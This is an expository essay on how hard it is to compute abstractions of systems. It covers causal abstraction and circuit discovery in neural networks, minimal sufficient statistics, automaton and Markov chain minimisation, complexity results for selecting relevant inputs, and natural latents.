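# How hard is it to compute the abstractions a system actually uses?

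## What does it mean for a system to use an abstraction, and what counts as hard to find?

An abstraction of a system is a simpler description of it, in which a few variables each stand for many of the system's parts. Temperature is an abstraction of the motion of molecules, and pseudocode is an abstraction of a program. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, are hard to follow without one. A network computes its output through a long series of additions and multiplications, using numbers called weights that come from training rather than from a programmer. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and overwrite any intermediate value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that, in this sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. They still lack a description that a person can follow, and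 researchers in mechanistic interpretability are looking for one. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory any method would need to solve a problem, so it bears on how hard that search is.

### A network that compares two pairs

In one task, the input is four objects a, b, c and d, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is True if a and b are equal and c and d are equal, or if both pairs are unequal, and False otherwise. For example, (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle) and (pentagon, square, triangle, square) give True, while (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) gives False. Psychologists have long used this task to test relational reasoning in children and animals. One obvious procedure is to compare a with b, compare c with d, and then compare the two answers.

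That procedure is a causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each from others. It has four input variables, two intermediate variables (*left* and *right*) and an output. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes the rest of the model by its usual rules. For example, we can force *left* to False, whatever a and b are, when the input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). Since *right* is still False, the two match, and the output changes from False to True.

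Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out this procedure. Each shape is entered as a pair of numbers, so there are eight input neurons. In the next layer, four neurons receive only the numbers for a and b, and all four are zero exactly when the two shapes are the same. Four more do the same for c and d. An abstraction map is a function from the states of a detailed model to the states of a simpler one. Here it is easy to write down, because four zeros in the first group mean that *left* is True, and any other pattern that an input can produce in that group means that *left* is False.

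We can test whether the network computes the two equalities on its way to the answer by intervening on both the network and the three-step procedure and comparing the results. Matching outputs without interventions would not settle it. On the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the network outputs False. If we overwrite the four neurons for c and d with their values from (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), where c and d are equal, the output flips to True. The procedure also gives True when *right* is switched to True. With three shapes, the network and the procedure agree on all 81 possible inputs, all 6,561 ways to combine one input with values borrowed from another, and all 531,441 ways to borrow from two others at once. This relation is called causal abstraction, and it means that intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening.

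A description is faithful if it behaves as the full system does on the stated inputs or interventions. Faithfulness comes in degrees, usually measured as the share of the borrowed-value tests on which the network and the procedure agree. A claim of faithfulness can be local, covering a given finite set of inputs, or global, covering every possible input.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is claimed to produce some behaviour. This differs from a Boolean circuit, which is a program made of logic gates. In the hand-built network, four neurons in the second hidden layer have only zero weights going in and coming out. Deleting them leaves every output unchanged, so the remaining network is a faithful circuit. A circuit identifies which components to examine, and an abstraction map assigns meaning to them.

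*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the part can get the property wrong. The four neurons for a and b meet all three. Their values track whether a equals b, overwriting them changes the output, and an intervention can make them register "equal" when the shapes differ. A neuron with no outgoing weights could carry the same information but would fail the second condition, because nothing downstream depends on it.

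### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

When checking a proposed abstraction, the researcher already has the network, the procedure and the map between them. An exhaustive check of the hand-built network takes half a million short runs, which a computer can do easily. With ten shapes instead of three, it takes a trillion runs.

To find an abstraction in a network, researchers have to work out which neurons correspond to each of the abstraction's variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a network on the same task until it made no errors, then looked for the variables *left* and *right* inside it. In a layer of 16 neurons, the smaller of the sizes they analysed, each neuron could belong to *left*, to *right* or to neither, which makes about 43 million assignments. In a layer of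 768, an ordinary width for a small language model, the number of assignments has 367 digits. They searched only groups of adjacent neurons, and their best match scored 0.60, compared with about 0.50 for chance.

Part of the trouble was that they were looking at single neurons. Two neurons can each hold a mixture of two quantities, just as each axis of a tilted map mixes north with east, and rotating the axes separates them. An alignment map is a reversible change of coordinates like this, applied to the network's activations before matching parts of them to variables. When Geiger and colleagues fitted a rotation by gradient descent (many small adjustments that each reduce the error), the score in the first hidden layer rose as high as 1.00.

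*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) points out that the whole network is a faithful circuit for its own behaviour. Finding a faithful circuit is therefore trivial, but people want small ones. A circuit is minimal if removing any part of it would break the behaviour, and minimum if the network contains no smaller faithful circuit. For example, a network might contain one working circuit of ten neurons and another of forty that share almost nothing. Someone who starts trimming in the wrong place can end up with the forty, unable to remove anything further.

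**Knowing which abstraction the system uses.** Suppose each object is either 0 or 1. The three-step procedure is then a Boolean circuit with three gates that outputs True exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1. Pairing a with c and b with d gives the same output on all sixteen inputs, and so does pairing a with d and b with c, so even a complete record of the network's behaviour can't show which pairs it compares. Using three shapes removes this ambiguity, since (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) gives False if the procedure compares a with b and c with d, but True if it compares a with c and b with d. Other procedures still fit the behaviour. For example, one that stores only the identity of a and leaves all the comparing to the last step also solves the task perfectly. Interventions gave evidence against that procedure, since the rotations fitted for it in the trained network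 never scored above 0.55.

Interventions do not always leave a single candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its circuits and found 85 that reproduce the behaviour perfectly. They also tried to match two candidate algorithms to its neurons and found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map is unrestricted, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. The task is therefore partly one of definition, and computing cannot finish it until researchers specify which maps are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard would use prediction to guide that choice. If a child passes the test with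 shapes and faces because she compares two relations, a good account of her procedure should predict that she will also pass when the faces become arrows.

Ontology identification means working out how the concepts in an AI system's model of the world correspond to human concepts. It also requires the variables to be ones that people already have.

### Sorting questions by difficulty

Complexity theory describes how the number of steps grows over an infinite family of cases, so a single network, such as the four-object one, is neither hard nor easy in this sense. The questions below therefore concern networks of any size, with any number of inputs, each paired with some proposed procedure or circuit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* measures an algorithm by its worst case, the largest number of steps it takes on any input of length n. A problem belongs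 to the class P, or polynomial time, when some algorithm keeps that number below a fixed power of n (up to a constant factor). *What does this network output on this input?* is in P, because the computer passes through each weight once. Algorithms that need around 2ⁿ steps take far longer. At n = 100, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Deciding whether the network and the procedure disagree on some input may take a long search, but anyone who has such an input can prove the disagreement by running both on it. Problems like this, whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checked proofs, make up the class NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast general algorithm.

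*Do they agree on every input?* This question is in the class coNP because a "no" answer has a short proof, namely a single counterexample, though a "yes" answer may not have one. Claims that an abstraction is faithful on every input have this form.

*Is there a circuit of at most twenty neurons that matches the full network on every input?* This question belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σp2, the class of problems about whether some choice works in every case. Even checking a given circuit is a coNP question, because one must rule out any input on which it differs from the network. If the claim is local and covers only a list of a hundred inputs, one can check a circuit by running it on each of them, and the question drops back to NP.

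Counting the inputs on which a system and a proposed abstraction disagree is a problem in the class #P, and it is at least as hard as deciding whether any such input exists. Computing an exact faithfulness score over all inputs requires this kind of counting. Estimating the score takes little computation, because a few thousand random runs give the share of inputs with a disagreement to within about two percentage points. But those runs will almost certainly miss a disagreement that occurs on one input in a billion, and that may be the one that matters for safety.

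One of several ways to ask for less is to look for an algorithm whose running time grows steeply only with some quantity that stays small. Finding a circuit of ten neurons among a thousand by trying every set of ten takes about 10²³ trials. An algorithm whose running time grew like 2ᵏ × n, for circuit size k and network size n, would need about a million steps. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of this kind: the running time may grow very quickly with k, but for any fixed k it grows only as a power of n, and that power is the same for every k. W[1]-hard problems are believed to have no such algorithm. Besides circuit size, Adolfi and colleagues consider the depth of the network, the width of its layers and the size of its weights as the small quantity.

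Another option is to accept a nearly optimal answer, such as a circuit at most five neurons larger than the smallest, or at most twice as large. A problem is inapproximable for a given tolerance when finding even such an answer is hard.

The last is to replace worst-case analysis with average-case analysis, which measures how much computation is needed on average for inputs drawn from some distribution. The networks that people train surely form an unusual distribution. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that so little is known about these problems that it makes sense to see first what can be solved without extra assumptions. That seems a fair place to start, but it leaves open how often the worst cases occur.

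### What a hardness proof proves

Almost every hardness result comes from a reduction, a fast procedure that turns each instance of an old problem into an instance of a new one with the same answer. If the old problem is hard, the new one must be too, since a fast method for the new problem would give a fast method for the old.

The two-pairs network can illustrate this. Satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether some assignment of True and False makes a logical formula true. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved independently in the early 1970s that every problem in NP reduces to it. For any formula, we can build a network with the inputs a, b, c and d plus one extra input for each variable in the formula. One part of the network computes the usual answer about the two pairs. A second part computes the formula, using a few neurons per logic gate. The final neurons flip the answer whenever the formula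 is true. This network agrees with the three-step procedure on every input exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A fast, always correct method for checking agreement would therefore solve SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

The conclusion assumes that P differs from NP, a conjecture that nearly all theorists accept and on which most hardness results rest. If P equaled NP, coNP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy would also equal P. Some harder problems, such as those complete for exponential time, have no polynomial algorithm whether or not P equals NP. The conclusion also applies only to the worst case. The proof uses a network deliberately built to contain an arbitrary formula, and it does not rule out a method that is fast on every network anyone has actually trained.

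### Tables and programs

A claim about how hard something is to compute means little unless we know how the input is written down. We can extend the 0/1 version of the example to thirty inputs, with output True when an even number of them are 1. A table of this function has 2³⁰ rows, a little over a billion, but a program for it fits on one line. Each additional input doubles the table but barely changes the program.

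Whether a problem counts as hard depends on how its input is written, because running time is measured against the input's length. Suppose we want to know whether a function with thirty binary inputs ever outputs False. If we are given the function's table, a computer can read down the last column in time proportional to the table's length. If we are given a program that computes the function, the same question is an NP question, and for an arbitrary program no known method avoids something like an exhaustive search in the worst case. Arithmetic has the same feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sixty-digit binary numeral already denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds, so a method that tries every smaller number as a divisor takes time exponential in the numeral's length.

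A succinct description of a system is a program or network that computes the system's behaviour without listing all its states. Every neural network of practical interest comes in this form, because a table of all its states would be too large to store. A theorem that a fast algorithm for finding abstractions exists can be consistent with a theorem that none exists, if the first assumes the algorithm is given the table and the second assumes it is given the network.

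In the trained network, the search over groups of neurons got no higher than 0.60, but a rotation then reached 1.00 on the same frozen weights, so the obstacle came from the method. The obstacle in the SAT argument is different because it applies to every method that must be right about every network. Most of what people would like to learn about real systems lies somewhere between these two cases, and the question is how much of the difficulty is intrinsic to the task and how much comes only from present methods.

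## How hard is it to find the smallest summary of a system?

Finding a system's smallest exact summary is easy if we have a list of every state it can be in. We group the states that require the same response, and those groups are the summary.

A standard example from statistics is a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p, which we flip three times to learn about p. There are eight possible sequences. A sequence with h heads has probability pʰ(1 − p)³⁻ʰ, so heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are equally probable whatever p is, and their order carries no information about it. We can therefore merge the eight sequences into four groups, for zero, one, two and three heads. Merging any of these groups would lose evidence. For example, a given sequence with two heads is p/(1 − p) times as probable as one with a single head, and that ratio changes with p. Statisticians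 call a summary that keeps all the evidence about an unknown quantity a sufficient statistic. The number of heads is the minimal sufficient statistic, meaning we can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. (It is also minimum in the sense used above, since no coarser summary keeps all the evidence.) With thirty flips, it reduces about a billion sequences to 31 groups.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, states the general principle as a theorem. Let F(s) be the response that state s requires, and let π(s) be what a summary keeps of s. A rule can recover F(s) from π(s) in every state exactly when states with the same π(s) always require the same response. If two states with the same π(s) required different responses, any rule would give both the same answer and get at least one wrong. Otherwise, each value of π goes with a single response, which the rule can look up. Grouping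 states by F is therefore the coarsest summary that always determines the required response, and it is unique apart from the names of the groups. For the coin, F is the way a sequence's probability varies with p.

### Machines with memory

Two states of a machine may give the same output now and different outputs later, so grouping them by current output can merge too much. Partition refinement starts with that grouping and splits groups until the states in each one behave the same way. For example, suppose a counter has the states 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each tick moves it on by one, and from 3 it returns to 0. Its only output is whether the current state is even or odd, so the first grouping is {0, 2} and {1, 3}. A tick takes both even states to odd states and both odd states to even states. No group has to split, so a machine with two states can produce exactly the same outputs as the counter.

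The result changes if the counter gives a signal only in state 0. The first groups are {0} and {1, 2, 3}. A tick takes 3 to 0 but leaves 1 and 2 in the large group, so 3 needs its own group. A tick now takes 2 to the group {3} but leaves 1 in {1, 2}, so 1 and 2 must be separated too. All four states are then in separate groups, so no smaller machine can produce the same outputs. Every split is necessary, because any two states that the method separates give different outputs after some number of ticks. When the splitting stops, no sequence of inputs can distinguish states that are still in the same group. The smallest machine is therefore unique, just as the coarsest summary of the coin flips was.

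A deterministic finite automaton is a machine like this that reads a string of symbols. Each symbol moves it from its current state to exactly one next state, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts or rejects the string. A simple version of partition refinement can take around n² steps for n states, because it may need n rounds and each round looks at every state. *The Tractability Frontier for NFA Minimization* (Martens, 2008) gives the best running time as O(n log n), citing a 1971 algorithm by John Hopcroft. When a group splits in two, Hopcroft's algorithm can often use only the smaller part to look for further splits. A state can land in the smaller part at most log₂ n times, since its group at least halves each time. For a million states and a fixed set of symbols, the algorithm takes roughly twenty million steps, while the simple version might need a trillion.

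The same method works for Markov chains, which move at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state, except that we now compare the total probability of moving into each group. Suppose a tick advances the even/odd counter with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The chance of landing on an odd state is 0.9 from both 0 and 2, so the two-state summary still works. But if state 2 advances with probability 0.89 instead, 0 and 2 have to be separated. Then 1 and 3 have to be separated too, because 1 leads to 2 and 3 leads to 0. With this change of one percentage point, the smallest summary has all four original states.

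### Changes that make the problem hard

An obvious remedy is to merge states that behave almost alike. *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) studies this for systems in which an agent picks an action in each state, and the state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The paper proves that finding the smallest process equivalent to a given one within a tolerance ε is NP-hard, even when the original is given as a complete table. Exact equivalence is much easier, and the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two processes are equivalent.

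Finding the smallest summary is hard partly because closeness does not sort states into groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, a state that advances with probability 0.90 is close to one that advances with probability 0.89 and to another at 0.91, but those two are not close to each other. Someone has to decide which one to group the middle state with, and in a large process each decision affects others. Even-Dar and Mansour offer an approximation algorithm that allows a somewhat larger summary and a somewhat looser tolerance. They also recommend measuring closeness by adding up the differences between transition probabilities instead of taking the largest. If one state is equally likely to lead to any of 500 states, and another is equally likely to lead to any of 500 different states, the largest difference is only 0.002, even though the two never lead to the same state.

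Incomplete data cause a similar difficulty. Suppose we have a list of strings, each marked as accepted or rejected, and want the smallest deterministic automaton that fits them. We can't see the automaton's states, so we must infer them from these marks. Two strings are compatible, meaning they could lead to the same state, unless the list shows that some continuation is accepted after one and rejected after the other. If the list has gaps, string A may be compatible with B, and B with C, even though A is not compatible with C.

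Choosing which strings share a state is then as hard as graph colouring, the problem of colouring a graph's vertices so that no two connected vertices have the same colour. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, describe a short proof by Zhang (2020). The proof uses one symbol for each vertex and one for each edge. For each edge joining two vertices v and w, the data include v followed by the edge's symbol as an accepted string and w followed by the same symbol as a rejected string, so v and w must lead to different states. Vertices that aren't joined by an edge can share a state. The graph can be coloured with K colours exactly when some automaton with K + 1 states fits the data, where the extra state is the start state. A triangle, for example, needs three colours and therefore four states.

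E. Mark Gold had already proved this kind of problem NP-hard in 1978. As Dumitru and colleagues note, Gold's proof was for a closely related type of automaton, with outputs on the transitions, and Lingg and colleagues adapted it in 2024. Accepting a larger automaton doesn't help much either. Pitt and Warmuth (1993) showed in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial* that if the smallest fitting automaton has m states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer with fewer than mᵏ states, for any constant k, unless P equals NP.

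The problem becomes easy again when the data are complete, meaning that the sample contains roughly every string up to a certain length. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin published a polynomial algorithm for this case in 1973. But Dumitru and colleagues proved that the problem is still NP-complete when the sample consists of all the prefixes of one binary string. An observer has this kind of sample after watching a machine through a single run and recording its output at every step, with no chance to reset it and try something else.

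The search also becomes harder if we allow nondeterministic automata, a more flexible kind of summary. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a string if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state. It can be much smaller than a deterministic automaton that does the same job. For example, checking whether the tenth symbol from the end of a string is a b takes 11 states with a nondeterministic automaton but 1,024 with a deterministic one, which has to keep track of the last ten symbols. However, the smallest nondeterministic automaton need not be unique, and Jiang and Ravikumar proved in 1993 that finding its size is PSPACE-complete, even when the input is a deterministic automaton. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. It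 contains NP, coNP and the whole polynomial hierarchy.

*Syntactic Minimization of Nondeterministic Finite Automata* (2021) outlines Jiang and Ravikumar's proof, which starts from the problem of deciding whether every string is accepted by at least one deterministic automaton in a list. This is hard because the shortest string that they all reject can be extremely long. For example, suppose six automata track the length of a string modulo 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and each rejects only when the length is one less than a multiple of its number. They have 41 states in total, but the shortest string that all six reject has 30,029 symbols. From any such list, Jiang and Ravikumar build a single deterministic automaton and a number k. If the list covers every string, a nondeterministic automaton with k states can replace the one they built. If the list misses any string, the replacement needs at least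 k + 1 states. Deciding whether k states are enough is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the list covers every string.

Restricting nondeterminism does not make minimisation easy. *The Tractability Frontier for NFA Minimization*, a paper that shares its title with Martens's talk, finds that "even the tiniest bit" of nondeterminism makes the problem NP-hard. Finding the smallest deterministic equivalent of a nondeterministic automaton is also hard. *Towards A Parametrized Complexity of Determinization* (2026) proves that even estimating its size to within a polynomial factor is PSPACE-hard. Martens notes that in practice people use bisimulation minimisation, a version of partition refinement. It runs fast and usually shrinks the automaton, but the result may be larger than necessary.

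Finally, the problem becomes impossible if the data are one string x of zeros and ones and we have no list of probability distributions that it might have come from. Algorithmic statistics replaces probabilities with the lengths of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A summary of x is a program that lists a finite set containing x, such as all strings of a thousand bits with exactly 700 ones. Picking out x from a set of size N takes another log₂ N bits. The summary is sufficient if its length plus log₂ N is within a fixed constant of K(x), and the minimal sufficient statistic is the shortest sufficient summary.

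No algorithm can find the smallest summary of every string. If one could, we could run the program it returned, count the members of the set that program describes, and so compute the string's complexity, K(x), to within a constant. We could then write a program that searches for the first string whose estimated complexity exceeds n and prints it. That program needs about log₂ n bits to specify n, plus a fixed number for the search. For large n, it is far shorter than the complexity of the string it prints, which is impossible because complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. The problem is therefore harder than PSPACE-complete problems and many NP-hard ones, which slow algorithms can solve.

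### When the system comes as a program

The fast methods for finding exact summaries all start by reading a list of states, which a succinct description does not provide. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) notes the same limit in planning, where the known algorithms run in polynomial time only if the states are listed one by one.

Simas works out how much harder the problem gets without a list, for a simple kind of summary that keeps some of a system's inputs and drops the rest. The running example is a controller with two hazard sensors, each reading 0 or 1. It should brake when they read 00, steer when they read 01, and continue when they read 10 or 11. It also has six diagnostic sensors that don't affect its choice. There are 256 possible readings and three responses, so the coarsest summary of any kind has three groups. A summary made up of sensors must keep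 both hazard sensors, because it can't distinguish 00 from 01 without the second, or 00 from 10 without the first.

The damage from removing a sensor is easy to overlook because one action may still score clearly higher than the others. In the example, braking scores 4 at 00 and steering scores 2 at 01, with the other actions scoring 0. If the second sensor is removed and the first reads 0, the average scores are 2 for braking, 1 for steering and 0 for continuing. Braking has the highest average, but it is the wrong choice at 01, which occurs a quarter of the time if the four hazard readings are equally likely. Simas therefore requires the remaining inputs to determine the full set of best actions, including ties, in every allowed state.

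The cost of meeting this requirement depends on how the states are given and on whether every combination of input values can occur.

| How the states are given | Checking whether one named input can go | Finding whether k inputs are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Table of every combination of yes/no inputs | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Table with some combinations missing | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Program, every combination allowed | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
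| Program, some combinations excluded | coNP-complete | Complete for the second level (Σp2) |

Several of these entries restate earlier work. The NP-completeness result, for example, goes back to Wong and Ziarko in 1985.

When every combination of input values is allowed, there is one smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine the required response. Suppose two sets of inputs, I and J, are each enough, and let s and s′ be states that agree on the inputs common to both. Build a third state t by taking the inputs in I from s and all the others from s′. Then t agrees with s on I and with s′ on J, so all three states require the same response. The inputs common to I and J are therefore enough on their own. Repeating this argument leaves a single smallest set, which contains exactly the inputs that can each change the response when changed alone.

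The argument fails if t is not an allowed state. Suppose the two hazard sensors always agree, so that only 00 and 11 can occur. Either sensor alone then distinguishes braking from continuing. Keeping either one gives a minimal set, so there is no unique smallest set.

Even when every combination of input values is allowed, it is hard to confirm from a program that one input can be dropped. This requires ruling out every pair of states that differ only in that input and have different sets of best actions. The hardness proof takes any logical formula and adds an input, x₀. The controller can accept or reject, and rejecting always scores 0. When x₀ is 0, accepting scores 1. When x₀ is 1, accepting scores 1 if the formula is true for the remaining inputs and 0, a tie with rejecting, if it is false. We can therefore drop x₀ exactly when the formula is true for every assignment, and deciding that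 is coNP-complete. The proof uses only two actions and two sets of best actions, so limiting either number to two does not make the problem easier.

If the program also excludes some combinations, solving the problem means choosing a set of inputs and checking it against every pair of allowed states. Problems of this form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Simas proves that this one is as hard as any problem at that level. The proof starts from a question of the form "is there a setting of the variables z that makes this formula true for every x?" Each variable in z gets two blocks of input bits, one for each of its values. For every way of picking one bit from each block, there is a pair of allowed states that differ only in those two bits and require different responses. Dropping a bit from both blocks would make such a pair indistinguishable, so the chosen set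 must include all of at least one block. The size limit allows only one whole block per variable, so any set that meets these requirements corresponds to a setting of z. Among the remaining states, two that require different responses match on all the chosen inputs exactly when some x makes the formula false under that setting.

A weaker requirement can make the choice of inputs harder. Suppose we require only that, for every reading of the remaining inputs, a single action has the highest average score, even if the original responses change. The hazard controller meets this requirement with no sensors, since continuing has the highest average score. But in general, deciding whether k inputs are enough combines choosing the inputs, checking every reading, and adding up scores over exponentially many hidden states. The problem is complete for a class that contains the whole polynomial hierarchy,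 even with two actions and independent, uniformly distributed inputs.

Multistep decisions bring back the difficulty that the counter illustrated. In one of Simas's examples, a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An agent can leave now for a reward of 3/4, or continue and guess the bit for a reward of 1 if the guess is right. An agent that sees the bit should continue, whatever the bit's value. Without the bit, guessing earns only 1/2 on average, so the agent should leave. Removing the bit therefore changes the best first action, even though the bit's value doesn't. Checking whether inputs can be removed is PSPACE-complete in these multistep problems if the number of steps counts towards the length of the problem's description.

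Simas checked part of this mathematics in Lean, a proof assistant in which a computer verifies each step. The Lean proofs cover finite statements, such as the theorem on coarsest summaries, the unique smallest set when every combination is allowed, and the central correspondences in the reductions. Simas gives ordinary written proofs for the rest, including the claims that problems belong to or are complete for a complexity class. Separate programs test small cases of the reductions exhaustively. For the result on choosing inputs when combinations are missing, one program tried all 32,192 sets of bits within the budget in the smallest version of the construction. Only the two intended sets passed the tests that don't depend on the formula, and the program then checked both against all 16 possible formulas.

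### Keeping more inputs than necessary

An auditor might accept a few extra inputs as long as no response changes. When the system is given as a table, a greedy algorithm does this reasonably well. For each pair of rows that require different responses, it must keep at least one input on which they differ. At each step, it keeps the input that satisfies the most remaining constraints. With M distinct constraints, it keeps at most 1 + ln M times the minimum number of inputs, or about eight times the minimum for a thousand constraints. It often does much better. Simas ran it on all 7,773 distinct systems of constraints with up to five inputs, after removing redundant constraints. It always found the minimum with four inputs or fewer, and at worst kept three inputs instead of two when there were five.

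With a program, no such guarantee is possible unless P equals NP. Given a formula with n variables, build a system whose inputs are a switch g and two strings x and y of n bits each. The system accepts when g is on and either the formula is true for x or x equals y. If the formula is true for every assignment, only the switch matters. If some assignment a makes it false, every input matters. For instance, when g is on and x and y both equal a, the system accepts, but flipping any bit of y stops it from accepting. A formula with 50 variables therefore gives a system that needs either one of its 101 inputs or all of them. Any algorithm that reliably kept fewer than 101 times the minimum could be used to decide whether the formula is always true. So in the worst case, keeping every input gives the best guarantee.

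### A classifier that can be checked in full

These results assume that the checker has no information about how the program works, but we can often find the answer from the program's form. The hazard controller's scores are 4(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) for braking, 2(1 − x₁)x₂ for steering and 4x₁ for continuing. The six diagnostic sensors do not appear in these expressions, so we can remove them without looking at any of the 256 readings.

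Symmetry can help as it did with the coin. If swapping the values of any two inputs never changes any action's score, only the number of inputs with each value matters. It also helps if the system's parts interact only in small groups arranged like a tree. Simas gives an example in which a chain of local checks answers the question for all inputs in time proportional to the size of the tree, as long as the branching is limited. In each case, someone first has to find the structure and confirm that it exists, and the running times don't include that work.

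Simas also tested the approach on a classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits. It receives each image as sixteen blocks, each with one of four brightness levels. The classifier is a decision tree that checks individual blocks in sequence until it reaches one of its 121 leaves, each of which gives a prediction. It classifies 76.7% of held-out images correctly, but the test concerned only which blocks one must keep to reproduce its predictions, whether or not they are correct.

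On the 510 distinct held-out inputs, eleven blocks are enough. Pairs of inputs with different predictions gave 21,203 distinct constraints. Simas removed those that followed from others, which left nineteen. A search through all 65,536 sets of blocks confirmed that eleven is the minimum, and the greedy algorithm also found it. Five sets of eleven blocks work, as one might expect when most combinations are missing from the list.

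If any combination of brightness levels can occur, the classifier has about 4.3 billion possible inputs and needs fifteen of its sixteen blocks. This set of fifteen is unique, as the theorem requires. The eleven blocks that Simas selected were enough for every available test image, but four more are necessary when all possible inputs are considered. For each of those four, two inputs that differ only in that block get different predictions.

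The tree's structure made the larger check quick. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, defined by the levels it allows for each block. Removing some blocks causes a conflict exactly when two leaves with different predictions share an allowed level for every remaining block. The 121 leaves together cover all 4.3 billion inputs, and there are at most 7,260 pairs of leaves to compare. Many of those inputs look nothing like handwriting, so fifteen may be more blocks than anyone needs in practice. Finding out would require specifying which images are plausible, but excluding some combinations would mean there is no longer guaranteed to be a single smallest set.

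## How hard is it to find the hidden variables that link a system's parts?

A sufficient statistic keeps all the information relevant to one chosen question. We can also look for variables that explain why a system's parts are correlated, without choosing a question first. Suppose we take two small samples from opposite ends of a sealed container of gas at equilibrium. If the molecules in one sample are moving fast on average, those in the other probably are too, because both samples have the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one sample from the details of the other. We can also measure the temperature accurately from either sample alone.

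Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a variable with both of these properties a natural latent. A latent is a variable that a model uses but nobody observes directly. For two observed parts X₁ and X₂ and a hidden variable Λ, mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, and redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ on their own. Either property is easy to get without the other. A complete copy of X₁ is a mediator because once we know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. A constant is redundant because we need no data to work it out. Mediation requires Λ to contain everything that the two parts share, even partially, but redundancy allows it to contain only what each part fully determines.

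### Translating between two people's concepts

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but explain the correlation with different hidden variables. All Alice knows about Bob's variable is that it mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be certain his variable determines hers exactly when hers is a natural latent.

The proof is short in the exact case. If Alice's variable is redundant, she can compute it as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂), and the two always agree. Given any value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so each value of Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's. Conversely, if every mediator determines Alice's variable, then X₁ and X₂ each determine it, because both are mediators, and so it is redundant. If Alice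 and Bob both use natural latents, each variable determines the other, and they differ only in the names of their values.

The theorem also has an approximate form, which measures uncertainty by entropy. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a variable whose value we know has none. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ still carry ε bits of information about each other once we know Bob's variable, and that either of them alone leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Then Bob's variable leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε is zero. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority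 side in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority side.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions, and Bob's variable must explain the whole correlation. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, with no limit on how long it takes to compute. Bob's variable could be an encrypted copy of X₁, which still determines Alice's variable but might take her centuries to decode.

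### Reading the variable off a table

If we have a table of the probability of every pair of values, we can quickly find an exact natural latent or show that there isn't one. We draw a dot for each value of X₁ and each value of X₂, and a line between two dots if that pair has positive probability. We then split the drawing into connected components, which are groups of dots linked by paths along the lines, and check whether X₁ and X₂ are independent within each component. If they are, the component that contains the pair is a natural latent, and if they aren't, no natural latent exists.

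In the following table, X₁ is the row, X₂ is the column, and the entries are percentages.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 9 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Lines connect rows 1 and 2 to columns a and b, and rows 3 and 4 to columns c and d, so there are two components. In the first, a and b occur in the ratio 3 to 7 in both rows, and in the second, c and d are equally likely in both rows. Within each component, knowing the row doesn't help to predict the column, so the name of the component is a natural latent with two values. If we swapped the 9 and the 21, the components would stay the same, but knowing the row would help to predict the column within the first one, so there would be no natural latent.

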